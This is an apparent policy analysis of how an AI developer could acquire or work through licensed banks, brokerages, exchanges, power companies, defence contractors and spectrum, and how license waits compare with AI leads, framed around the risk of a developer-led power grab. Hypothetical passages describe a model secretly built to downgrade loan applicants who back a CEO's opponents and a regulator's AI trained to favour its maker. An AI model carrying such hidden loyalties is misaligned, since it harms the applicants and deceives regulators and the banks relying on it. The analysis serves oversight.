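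Someone who inherits shares, receives them as a genuine gift or takes them to settle an old debt can acquire them first and notify the Federal Reserve within 90 days. Buying a loan already in default in order to seize the shares securing it doesn't qualify, because the Federal Reserve presumes that the buyer of such a loan has bought the shares. Regulators sometimes catch missing approvals years later. National Law Review describes merger applications in which regulators asked for a list of shareholders with 10 percent or more, compared it with their own records, and demanded biographical reports and fingerprint cards from anyone they had never approved.

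The process can be much shorter in an emergency. The Federal Reserve can waive the public comment period if waiting would seriously threaten the bank, and it can skip consulting the state supervisor if the bank will probably fail. During a banking panic, a founder with billions in cash might be the only buyer able to act in time, and officials would have good reasons to limit their questions.

In the European Union, supervisors have 60 working days from a complete notification to assess anyone who wants to acquire 10 percent or more of a bank. They can pause this period once, usually for up to 20 working days, to get more information.

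### A brokerage in 30 days, with a catch

A new brokerage waits four to six months for FINRA, and longer if its business is unusual. A buyer can own an existing one after 30 days. FINRA's *Changes of Ownership or Control* explains that the rule requires "advance notice—but not prior approval" when someone reaches 25 percent of a firm for the first time, even if he gets there in small steps. (A merger of two brokerages does need approval first.)

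FINRA still decides whether to approve the purchase, using the same standards it applies to new members. According to FINRA's *Application for Approval of Change in Ownership, Control, or Business Operations*, it has 45 days to decide if it has no questions, and otherwise 30 days from the last answer or interview. After 180 days, the firm can ask FINRA's board to force a decision. FINRA can restrict the firm's activities while the application is pending.

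Suppose a developer applies to FINRA on March 1 for approval to buy a brokerage, completes the purchase on March 31, and FINRA rejects the application at the end of August. By then, the developer has owned the brokerage for five months. It normally has 60 days from the rejection to file a new application, undo the purchase or withdraw the firm's registration, and it can't do business as the firm's owner until the matter is settled.

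Five months could cover a good part of a private lead, but the developer probably couldn't use the time for what it wanted. A brokerage can change owners before FINRA has decided, but it generally has to wait for the decision before making a material change to its business. For example, if the developer bought a brokerage that sells mutual funds to retirees, it generally couldn't have an AI system make markets in options there until FINRA agreed.

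The rule also depends on the firm to report the change. *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failing to Obtain Approvals on Ownership* describes a firm in which a single company twice came to own more than 25 percent. The firm applied for approval five years after the first change and more than a year after the second, and it settled with FINRA.

### Exchanges with a license for sale

Derivatives exchanges are the clearest case of buying a license-holder to avoid the wait. An exchange must notify the CFTC within ten business days of committing to transfer 10 percent or more of its equity. The text of the rule in LegalFix's *Information relating to contract market compliance* does not require the CFTC to approve the buyer. The agency can demand proof that the exchange still meets its legal obligations, and if the deal requires new exchange rules, the exchange must file those in the usual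 way.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, had stopped serving Americans in 2022 under a settlement with the CFTC over its lack of a license. On July 21, 2025, Polymarket (2025) announced that it had completed its $112 million purchase of the company that owned the licensed exchange QCX and the clearinghouse that settles its trades. QCX had waited about three years for its license, which it received on July 9. Federal investigations of Polymarket had ended only the week before the announcement, according to Fortune (2025).

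If Polymarket had applied for its own license, the CFTC would have reviewed the company and its record before letting it run an exchange. Instead, Polymarket bought QCX, which already had a license that the CFTC had granted based on someone else's application. The $112 million price comes to about $3 million for each of the 37 months that QCX waited for its license. That overstates the price of the license, since Polymarket also got the clearinghouse and QCX's technology, but even the full amount would be a minor expense for a leading AI developer.

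Polymarket did not reopen to Americans as soon as it had the license. In its announcement, it promised only that they would have access "in the near future". It may also have discussed the purchase with the CFTC beforehand, which would have given officials more influence than the rule did.

Four years earlier, the American arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX made a similar purchase when it bought LedgerX. On August 31, Fortune (2021) reported that the deal would give FTX broad authority to expand in American derivatives. It closed within eight weeks. On October 25, *FTX Completes LedgerX Acquisition* (Lambert, 2021) listed three CFTC registrations that came with the purchase: for a futures exchange, a swaps trading platform and a clearinghouse.

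FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. LedgerX stayed solvent, and the rules that protected its customers' money applied regardless of who owned it. Regulation of the exchange therefore worked tolerably well, but there was hardly any check on its buyer. Preventing a coup depends more on checking the buyer, because the danger lies in the owner.

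Other new exchanges have found buyers as quickly as QCX did, so anyone with patience and an acceptable record might apply for a license, wait, and sell the exchange to someone in a hurry. A developer that expects to gain a lead could also prepare by buying a small licensed exchange early and leaving it nearly idle.

### Nine months to buy a power company

A developer that only wants to trade electricity would gain nothing by buying a license-holder. FERC can authorize a new trader in about 60 days, whereas it has 180 days to decide on a purchase and can extend that by up to 180 more. If it neither decides nor extends in the first 180 days, the law treats the purchase as approved. Buying makes sense for assets that take years to build, such as power plants, because a running plant already has its permits and grid connection. In August 2026, *FERC approves TransAlta, PowerTransitions gas-fired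 power plant deals* (Howland, 2026) reported that PowerTransitions had permission to buy a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant in New York for an "energy campus".

Buying may also be the only way to become a utility in states where existing companies have a monopoly. AES owns the electric utilities AES Indiana and AES Ohio, which together have 1.1 million customers. In March 2026, the Swedish investment group EQT (2026) announced that its infrastructure fund and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners would buy AES, along with the California state employees' pension fund and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The price was $15 a share, or $10.7 billion in total, and about $33.4 billion including AES's debts.

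The companies signed the agreement on March 1. T&D World and the filing summaries at secwatch.observer list these decisions on the way to closing:

- AES's own stockholders approved the sale.
- The federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks approved it.
- The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved it.
- The European Commission approved it without conditions on October 15.
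- New York's utility regulator ruled on October 19 that it didn't need to review the merger further.
- Agencies in several other countries approved it.
- FERC gave the last required approval on November 17.

*AES merger clears EU Commission and NYPSC* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives the New York and European dates, and *AES wins final FERC approval for $15.00/share takeover by GIP/EQT consortium* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives the FERC date. On December 2, AES (2026) announced that the sale was complete, 276 days after the signing. By then, the deal's value including debt had grown to about $35.1 billion. Didymus (2026), in *Deal Roundup*, counts it among the largest buyouts ever of a listed power company.

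The regulatory review period also excludes the time it takes to agree on a deal. The press first reported in July 2025 that AES might be sold, so the whole process took about 17 months. The buyers offered 40 percent more than the average share price in the month before those reports.

These buyers went through more reviews than most new power companies do. Regulators in Ohio were concerned with prices, those in Europe with competition, and those in Washington with foreign influence. If an AI developer bought AES, it would also take over agreements to supply 11.8 gigawatts to major technology firms, some of which might be its competitors. FERC considers whether a merger harms competition in electricity, but it isn't clear that anyone on the list would have to consider competition in AI.

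### Buying a company that already has a clearance

A developer can't apply for its own facility clearance, but it can buy a defense contractor that has one. If the buyer is American, the two companies can complete the deal without waiting for DCSA's approval. The contractor reports the change of ownership and any new managers, and DCSA decides how the change affects the clearance. Cleared employees can usually continue classified work during the review.

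The contractor's clearance doesn't extend to its buyer, however. As the parent company, the developer has to get its own clearance or accept exclusion from the classified work. The purchase gives the developer cleared staff and removes the need to find a sponsor, but a founder who wants to run the contractor himself still has to pass a background check for a personal clearance.

DCSA reviews foreign buyers earlier and much more closely. The contractor must tell DCSA when serious talks begin, and it should have a plan to limit the buyer's influence ready before the deal closes. If it doesn't, DCSA can suspend the contractor's eligibility, and the buyer may be left owning a defense company that can't do its classified work.

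### SpaceX buys xAI

On February 2, 2026, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI, his AI company. The acquisition took effect that same day, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its share sale. SpaceX paid in its own stock, reportedly valuing xAI at $250 billion and itself at $1 trillion. The deal gave ownership of a frontier AI developer to a company that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes as built on government contracts and a growing satellite network.

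SpaceX probably didn't need approval for any of its own licenses when it bought xAI. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) names dozens of lawyers who worked on the deal but no regulator that had to approve it. Change-of-control rules apply when a license-holder gets a new controlling owner. SpaceX kept its satellite and spectrum licenses, and Musk controlled the company before and after the deal. The prospectus describes SpaceX and xAI as "entities under common control" and says Musk is expected to still be able to decide shareholder votes after SpaceX goes public.

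SpaceX presumably kept its security clearances in the same way. It would have had to report the merger to DCSA if the merger changed its answers about foreign ownership, but the exchange of shares made such a change less likely. At those valuations, xAI's shareholders received about 20 percent of the combined company. A foreign fund with 10 percent of xAI would have ended up with 2 percent of SpaceX, well under the 5 percent at which a contractor must report a foreign owner.

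One possible exception on xAI's side was the payments business of its social network, X, which had obtained money-transmitter licenses from most states. States generally review a new controlling owner of such a business. Musk was still at the top of the ownership chain, but SpaceX had been added to it, so some states may have required notice or consent.

The FCC's review depends partly on which company is the buyer. If xAI had bought SpaceX, SpaceX's licenses would have come under a new parent company, and the FCC would have expected an application. The application would probably have been simple, because Musk would have controlled both companies. An AI developer with different owners would have needed the FCC's full review to buy SpaceX.

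A satellite operator or a defense contractor can generally buy an AI developer without asking its licensing agency, but a bank's parent company can't, because of the limits on combining banking with other business. The FCC first judged Musk as the owner of a rocket and satellite company, because it began licensing SpaceX many years before he founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX's merger with xAI gave the agency no new occasion to judge him as the owner of a leading AI developer.

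Few insiders already control a company like SpaceX. An insider who doesn't might have a small satellite operator buy his much larger developer and pay him in shares, so that the license-holder is again the buyer on paper. But the shares would give him control of the satellite operator, so he would still need the FCC's approval.

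## Can an AI company act through someone else's license?

An AI company can act through someone else's license by selling software to the license-holder, bringing it customers or buying what it produces, usually without applying for a license of its own. The license-holder stays legally responsible for the business, so the regulator deals mainly with the license-holder. The AI company avoids the ownership checks that apply to anyone who founds or buys a licensed company, but it depends on a partner that may end the arrangement.

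| What the AI company gets | Who holds the license | What the regulator learns about the AI company | Who can end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts for its customers | A partner bank | Its policies, procedures and compliance reports | Either side, after the notice in the contract; a regulator, by an order against the bank |
| Sales of AI models to brokers and funds | The broker or fund manager | Usually nothing, unless an examiner asks | Either side can stop almost at once, if the contract allows it |
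| Electricity for 20 years | The plant's owner | At most its name and the contract's terms | Neither side can leave cheaply |
| Military users on classified networks | A cleared contractor or cloud provider | Mostly how secure the system is | The Pentagon or the contractor, though replacing the model takes longer |
| Use of a mobile network | A carrier | Who it is, if it leases spectrum; less if it resells service | The carrier, under the contract; the FCC, if someone breaks its rules |

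### Mercury's partner banks

Mercury had more than 200,000 customers before it applied to form its own bank. According to Mercury (2025), insured partner banks such as Choice Financial Group and Column held their deposits. Mercury built the product and worked with the banks to spot suspicious activity. Each customer also had a contract with the partner banks, so that they could still reach their money if Mercury failed.

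Regulators learned a fair amount about Mercury through its partner banks. During audits and examinations, Mercury supplied its policies, procedures and reports, and examiners tested how the banks handled money laundering, fair lending and supplier risk. But Mercury's founders didn't have to submit fingerprints and personal finances to the OCC, as the organizers of a new bank must. An AI developer could offer accounts the same way, and examiners who read its compliance manual would have little reason to ask about its unreleased models.

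Mercury's split from Evolve Bank & Trust shows how such a partnership can end. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to fix its risk controls and to get approval before taking on new fintech partners. Crosman reports in *Business banking fintech Mercury, bank partner Evolve split* that Mercury announced in March 2025 that it was leaving, a few weeks after another fintech, Dave, had moved to a different bank. Banking Dive reports that only a small percentage of Mercury's customers had accounts at Evolve, and that Mercury moved them to its other banks.

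Those customers had to pass new identity checks and accept new terms, according to The Paypers' *Mercury ends its collaboration with Evolve Bank* (2025). Sacra's *Mercury migrates banks and grows to $650M* reports that their old accounts and debit cards eventually stopped working, so they had to update their payment details everywhere. Mercury survived the switch because it had other partner banks. A regulator that wanted to shut Mercury out of banking would have had to act against several banks supervised by different agencies.

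Mercury still wants its own charter, which would let it offer banking directly instead of through partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fintech Firm Mercury Applies for National Bank Charter* (2025).

### AI models for brokers and funds

In 2023 Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI didn't need to register as a broker or investment adviser, because Morgan Stanley's registered staff still advised the clients. A hedge fund could go further and let a developer's model choose its trades. The fund's manager would have to describe its methods in general terms on Form ADV, but probably wouldn't have to name the model or its developer. If the developer sold stock picks rather than software, however, it might count as an adviser itself.

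A company can also get the faster licenses itself and rely on a contract only for the slowest one. Mercury's investment arm is registered with the SEC as an adviser but uses Apex Clearing, a FINRA-regulated brokerage, for brokerage services. Mercury thus avoids FINRA's much longer review of new brokerages.

Brokers and advisers remain responsible for work they outsource. In 2022 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required advisers to investigate and monitor the suppliers of their most important functions, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. An adviser still has a general duty to its clients, but no general SEC rule specifies what it must learn about an AI developer before relying on the developer's model.

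### Microsoft and the Crane nuclear plant

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The contract gave the owner, Constellation, a reason to restart the reactor, renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation (2024) called the contract its largest power purchase agreement and expected the plant to add about 835 megawatts to the grid. The reactor could restart as early as 2027, a year ahead of the original plan, after the grid operator PJM approved an early connection, according to World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart*.

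Constellation deals with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Microsoft doesn't need a nuclear license. The limits on foreign ownership of reactors don't apply to Microsoft either, because it is a customer. A developer with large investments from Persian Gulf funds could sign the same contract without answering the questions a reactor's owner would face.

The contract gives Microsoft only limited independence, because Crane will feed the regional grid and Microsoft's data centers draw their power from that grid. Orrick's *Microsoft Signs 20-Year PPA with Constellation* (2024) describes the purchase as part of Microsoft's goal of matching its data centers' power use in the PJM region with carbon-free energy. The data centers would keep running if regulators closed the reactor, but a local utility could disconnect them even while Crane was producing at full power. Neither company can easily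 leave the contract, since a party that breaks a long power contract normally owes the other damages.

### Leased spectrum and resold service

*Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) set out FCC rules that made it much easier to lease spectrum. Under one type of lease, the license-holder keeps control of the frequencies, and the two companies notify the FCC, normally 21 days before the new user starts transmitting. They don't need prior approval, according to the text of the rule reproduced by Chan Robles. Buying spectrum, as SpaceX did from EchoStar, takes far longer.

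Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the license-holder remains "directly and primarily responsible" for the user's compliance, and the lease can't last longer than the license. If the user takes control of the frequencies, the companies need a different kind of lease, which requires the FCC's approval. A developer that secretly ran a carrier's network under the simpler lease could face the same dispute over control that DISH lost.

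A company can resell mobile service without holding any spectrum. Google, a leading AI developer, sells mobile service as Google Fi, which runs on T-Mobile's network. Before SpaceX had permission to buy EchoStar's licenses, the analyst Walt Piecyk suggested in Communications Daily that a resale deal could make SpaceX a wireless operator without huge investments and help spread Grok, xAI's AI model. He also thought carriers might resist. They would have good reason to, since a reseller competes with them for customers. They also have power over a reseller's prices because it depends on their network.

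### Classified networks

Anthropic reached classified military users in 2024 through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. The government checked whether the cloud could protect classified information. Anthropic's employees needed clearances only if they would see that information, so a developer that delivers a model and never sees how the military uses it may reveal very little to the government about its owners and managers.

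The Pentagon can decide to drop a supplier at any time, as it did when it began removing Anthropic's Claude from its networks. But carrying out that decision could take months, because the contractors and military units that built tools on the model have to replace it in each tool, test the replacements and retrain the users.

### What banks must ask their AI suppliers

Banking has the most developed rules on suppliers. In 2023, federal agencies issued guidance that covers a bank's whole relationship with a supplier, from planning and background checks to the contract, monitoring and termination. Under the guidance, using a supplier doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and legally.

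In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk with a lighter version. A bank would apply heightened oversight only if a failure could cause real harm or a significant breach of the law, and only if that was reasonably likely. Examiners would defer to a bank's reasonable judgments and couldn't act against it just for ignoring the guidance, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They could still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law.

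Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment on the proposed guidance until December 16, 2026. The 2023 guidance applies until the agencies finish the new version. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) advises fintechs not to expect easier treatment from their partner banks, because the banks would remain liable.

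A bank's checks on its suppliers may not detect disloyalty. The bank is supposed to estimate how likely a supplier is to fail, so it would look at outages, data breaches and financial trouble. An AI developer with an excellent record on all three would look safe, even if its chief executive planned to misuse the model later.

Banks also have separate federal guidance on checking the statistical models they use, including models from suppliers. The agencies revised it in April 2026 and left out generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring formula but not the AI systems that frontier developers sell. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI before they decide what to do.

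In October 2026, examiners from the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people stay involved in key decisions and how a bank can shut an agent down, according to sources cited by Reuters in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). They also asked about Chinese-developed technology. These questions are sensible, but a bank can answer them only from what its supplier has told it. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, warns that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into.

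The Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine some companies that provide services to banks, without waiting for them to apply for anything. But the agencies have few spare examiners, and it isn't settled which technology companies the law covers. Four trade groups discuss these limits in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) and point out that there are few enough important cloud companies and AI developers to make examining them manageable.

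### How much do banks and the military depend on a few developers?

The trade groups say nearly all banks depend on a few cloud companies and "an emerging cohort" of AI developers. They say banks often can't find out how a model was built or how it performed in tests, and can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The groups have an interest in saying this, because they want examiners to stop criticizing banks for failing to get information that suppliers won't provide. They also give no market shares.

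Others with less at stake have similar concerns. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, examined financial firms' reliance on a small number of AI suppliers, but found that the firms were adopting generative AI cautiously. The rating agency Moody's warned in August 2026 that an outage at one large AI provider could spread across many banks, and that dominant suppliers could gain pricing power. Moody's also says banks can protect themselves, for example by using open-source models, hiring several suppliers and keeping control of their own data, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent*.

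Data gives banks some bargaining power with AI developers. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that developers need banks' private records to make general-purpose models better at specialized work, and that banks fear sharing them would train future competitors. A bank with a few thousand customers has much less to bargain with than JPMorgan does.

The military has spread its purchases more widely, at least formally. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 cover eight companies, although some of them mainly supply chips or cloud services. The agreements also don't show how much the military uses each company's products, so it could still rely mostly on one model.

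### Influence without ownership

Suppose 400 small banks use the same developer's model to screen business loans, and each bank gets 50 applications a month. The developer's chief executive has the model secretly mark down 1 percent of the applicants, all of them companies that support his political opponents. The model would hurt 200 applicants a month, but each bank would see only one suspicious refusal every two months. Fair-lending tests check for discrimination by race, sex and similar traits, so they probably wouldn't detect this pattern.

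The developer in this example owns no bank shares, so the Federal Reserve would have trouble treating it as an owner. The chief executive never had to apply for a license, so he hasn't lied on an application or recruited a nominee. This is probably the widest gap in the licensing system for someone who wants influence over an industry. Using it is a poor way to gain independence, though, because the banks keep the deposits and can switch the model off.

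How much that threat matters depends on what the banks would use instead. A bank that still has its loan officers and last year's software could go back to them within days. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers might put up with a supplier it distrusts. The trade groups want examiners to pay more attention to whether a bank can isolate a failing system and switch to another supplier or a manual backup. They have outages and errors in mind, but the same preparation would make it easier to drop a disloyal supplier.

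To get its model into hundreds of banks, the developer also has to let outsiders use it. Customers and security researchers can test the model, and competitors can study what it does. The developer could keep its best system private and sell a weaker one, which would protect its lead but make it easier for banks to find a substitute. If the developer built a hidden loyalty into the model it sold, it would have to keep every customer from discovering it.

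## Does the wait outlast an AI lead, and can AI shorten it?

Getting a bank charter, a security clearance or a large block of spectrum usually takes longer than freely available AI models take to catch up with the best commercial ones. But a developer can keep improving its systems while it waits, so it may still be ahead when the license arrives. AI can write part of an application in a day, but drafting is only a small part of the wait.

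### Four months behind, four months to double

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It scores each model by combining the results of many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it measured the lag as the time since the best model of any kind was last not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the earlier model.

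According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Length is measured by how long a task takes a person, and a task counts if the AI completes it about half the time. At that rate, an eight-month approval, such as a Secret facility clearance, spans two doublings. If a developer's best model could do 12-hour tasks when the developer applied, its best model eight months later could do 48-hour tasks.

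| Permission or purchase | Wait | Growth in task length during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a brokerage | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Authority to trade wholesale power | 2 months | 1.4 times |
| OCC's first decision on a bank | 4 months | 2 times |
| Secret facility clearance | 8 months | 4 times |
| Buying AES | 9 months | 5 times |
| Final approval of a bank, on Bisanz's estimate | 18 to 20 months | 23 to 32 times |
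| Permit to build TerraPower's reactor | 2 years | 64 times |

The last column assumes that the trend continues, which is not guaranteed, but the figures are in line with recent experience. According to Anthropic, its best model could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024 and 12-hour tasks two years later, a 180-fold increase in task length.

### Is the lead gone when the license arrives?

Suppose that in January a developer has a model that can do 12-hour tasks. The best open model is four months behind and can do 6-hour tasks. The developer starts the process for a facility clearance, which takes eight months. By May, anyone can download a model as good as the developer's January model. By September, when the clearance arrives, open models can do 24-hour tasks. If the developer's plan depended on the January model's lead, it no longer works.

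But the developer has probably kept improving its models. If it did so at the same pace, its September model can do 48-hour tasks. It is still four months ahead, and the gap in task length has grown from 6 hours to 24. With a steady four-month lag, each model loses its advantage after four months, but the developer can stay ahead indefinitely. If its AI also speeds up its research, as Forethought expects, the lead could grow during the wait.

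A developer whose lead comes from one discovery that rivals can copy has much more to lose from waiting for licenses than one that keeps making discoveries. The second kind poses the greater coup risk, and it can continue its research without a bank charter or security clearance. It does need electricity, so delays in permitting power plants could slow its research.

The wait still gives other people time. For eight months the developer can't use its advantage in the licensed business, while established companies in that business can adopt AI only a few months behind the developer's. Officials can also use the time to learn what the developer can do.

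All of this assumes that the developer applies on the day its lead begins. A developer that expects to be ahead in two years can apply now and have its license ready. Approval for a new bank would lapse if unused, but the developer could open a small, ordinary bank and run it until its lead begins.

### A lead the public can't see

Epoch AI's four-month figure is a poor guide to how long a private lead lasts, because Epoch can score only models that have been through enough public tests. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. If a developer uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after that, nobody can download an equally good model for the first nine months, which is long enough for the developer to get a Secret facility clearance.

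The public comparison may also make open models look better than they are. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If the same were true of Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking and related skills, which matter more to a coup than most other skills.

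A lag also measures only past progress. On another index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, yaroslavvb calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). The best closed model at the time scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag can't be used to predict when an open model would reach that score.

However, the developer's closest competitor may be another closed developer rather than an open model. If that rival is six weeks behind, the private lead lasts six weeks, whatever happens to open models. The rival could also apply for the same licenses.

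### Where the months go

AI can speed up some parts of a license application much more than others.

| Stage | Typical length | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Weeks to months | Write most of the text and look for gaps |
| Agency review | About 4 months for the OCC's first decision on a bank | Help officials find information, and help applicants answer questions |
| Public comment | 30 days for a new national bank | Nothing, because the rules set the length |
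| Background checks | 6 to 8 months for a clearance | Search records, but not replace officials' judgment |
| Building or preparing to open | 4 months to a year for a bank, often years for a power plant | Write policies and software, but not pour concrete |

Some stages overlap. The 30-day comment period for a new bank runs during the OCC's review, so abolishing it would save no time if the review still took four months.

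Suppose a bank needs 4 months to draft its application, 7 months for the OCC's review and 12 months to prepare for opening, for a total of 23 months. The last two numbers are close to Bisanz's general estimate, and the first is a guess. If AI eliminated the drafting time, the bank would save 4 months, or about 17 percent, and would still wait 19 months.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process runs *s* times faster, the whole process takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its original time. Here *p* is 4/23, so even drafting thirty times faster only cuts the total to a little over 19 months. Anthropic has met the same limit in its own work, where Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase and human review has become a bottleneck.

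AI could also save some time during the review, because an agency that asks rounds of questions, as FINRA does, spends part of the review waiting for the applicant's answers. If the applicant took 2 of the 7 months in the bank example to answer, and AI made the answers nearly instant, the total saving would rise to 6 months, or 26 percent.

The 12 months of preparation could be shortened the most, but money may matter more than AI in doing so, since a rich developer wouldn't have to spend months raising capital and recruiting bankers. Erebor went from conditional approval to its charter in about four months. At that pace, the bank in the example would need 15 months instead of 23, even if AI wrote none of the application.

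### Who is using AI to write applications?

In banking, the evidence that applicants are using AI is mostly suspicion. After the OCC warned in June 2026 that it would return incomplete applications, two advisers speculated to Stewart that applicants had used AI to write them. Michele Alt of Klaros Group said AI "can spit out an application in a few minutes" but can't do the analysis behind it, such as working out how the bank would fare in different economic conditions. The OCC didn't respond to Stewart's request for an interview. Alt also said applicants were racing to file during the current administration, which could explain hasty applications even if no one used AI.

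The OCC's complaints about applications don't suggest that drafting them faster would help. Simpson Thacher's *OCC Signals Heightened Focus on De Novo Charter Application Quality* (2026) advises that the agency expects a mature application that doesn't depend on later rounds to fix basic weaknesses. If the organizers haven't decided how their new product will work, an AI system can only describe it vaguely or make something up.

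The evidence is better for nuclear power, because government laboratories have run pilots. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that an AI tool from Everstar had converted safety documents for a generic reactor design into 208 pages of a license application. The tool took one day, and the department says a team of people typically needs four to six weeks.

The saving was large but covered only a small part of the job. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that the 208 pages made up a single chapter. Experts had already written the safety documents and the detailed instructions that the AI followed. An expert reviewer rated the result "Revision 0", meaning a first version. The tool sometimes confused a part's safety limits with its normal operating range. If a pipe normally runs at 300 to 500 degrees and is safe up to 700, swapping those numbers in an application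 could get a dangerous temperature approved or a harmless one treated as an emergency.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Idaho National Laboratory in which an AI tool wrote one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical small reactor. Nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the usual writing time, but nobody timed them. The draft contained serious errors. It described emergency cooling systems from a different kind of reactor and gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility can hold only reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It also included leftover conversations between the AI agents that wrote it.

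The laboratory used GPT-4o, an old model, because its secure government cloud offered nothing newer at the time. A frontier developer with an unreleased model would probably get a much better draft, so the pilot is a lower bound on what AI can do here.

Another widely repeated figure has weaker support. The Department of Energy cites a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), a program it funds, for the claim that AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review by as much as 50 percent. That study, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), describes how NRIC planned to test the tools, and it presents the figure as the approach's potential rather than a measured result.

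Companies have also begun to use AI on real permit applications. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, who founded TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check designs and handle paperwork, including permits from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Jackson Harter, a scientist at the Idaho laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets him 70 to 90 percent of the way and that the expert remains responsible for the result.

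### AI at the regulator

The NRC uses AI mostly to find information. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, uses NRC documents to answer employees' questions. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that most of the agency's other uses were still pilots in March. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency is rewriting its AI strategy and that its chief AI officer wants technical reviewers to find relevant information faster.

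Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, estimate how much time fuller use of AI could save in reviewing a new reactor design. In their baseline, a conventional review takes 42 months and involves 4,000 formal questions from the NRC. They calculate that the review would take about 21 months if the NRC and the applicant both used AI for drafting, and about 15 if their AI systems could also exchange routine questions directly. People would still approve the important steps.

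Their assumptions about the hardest questions determine both totals:

| Part of the process | AI drafts on both sides | AI systems also talk to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the application | 180 days | 180 days |
| Physics calculations | 105 days | 105 days |
| Human review | 126 days | 126 days |
| Passing documents back and forth | 210 days | 35 days |
| Total | 621 days | 446 days |

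The extra saving comes entirely from the paperwork between the two organizations. In a mock review, the AI systems settled two rounds of technical questions in under two minutes, while one formal round usually takes 60 to 90 days. But these totals come from a model, and nobody has licensed a reactor this way. AI might also shorten the physics calculations. Researchers at the University of Wyoming and the Idaho laboratory are using it to link existing simulation programs so that they run faster and replace some physical experiments.

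Agencies can also save time without AI. Dave and colleagues note that the NRC shortened some reviews for operating reactors by 40 percent through ordinary process improvements.

Using AI to review applications creates a new risk for a regulator, which has to trust the company that made the AI. SimplifAI, for example, runs on an OpenAI model. If a developer secretly trained an agency's model to favor it, the model could steer officials away from problems in the developer's own application. An NRC official quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* said that staff always check what the AI produces. Checking takes time, so an agency under pressure to move faster would be tempted to stop doing it.

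### Could faster drafting make the queue longer?

If AI makes applications easier to write, agencies may receive more of them. Suppose an agency can decide four applications a month and usually receives three. If AI doubles that to six, the backlog grows by two a month. After a year, 24 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits an extra six months. In the earlier example, AI could save at most four months of drafting, so the applicant would be worse off.

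There is no good evidence that AI has caused a flood of license applications. The OCC is receiving far more applications than before, but Alt attributes the increase to political timing. For many licenses, writing the application isn't the main obstacle. AI can't supply a new bank's capital or a sponsor for a facility clearance. A flood is more likely where applying requires little, as it does for permission to trade electricity.

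Agencies can also protect themselves from careless applications. The OCC (2026), for example, sends incomplete ones back. A polished application with errors in the details is harder to deal with, because an experienced official has to read it closely to find them. Alt says some bank applications already look good until a veteran regulator goes through the details.

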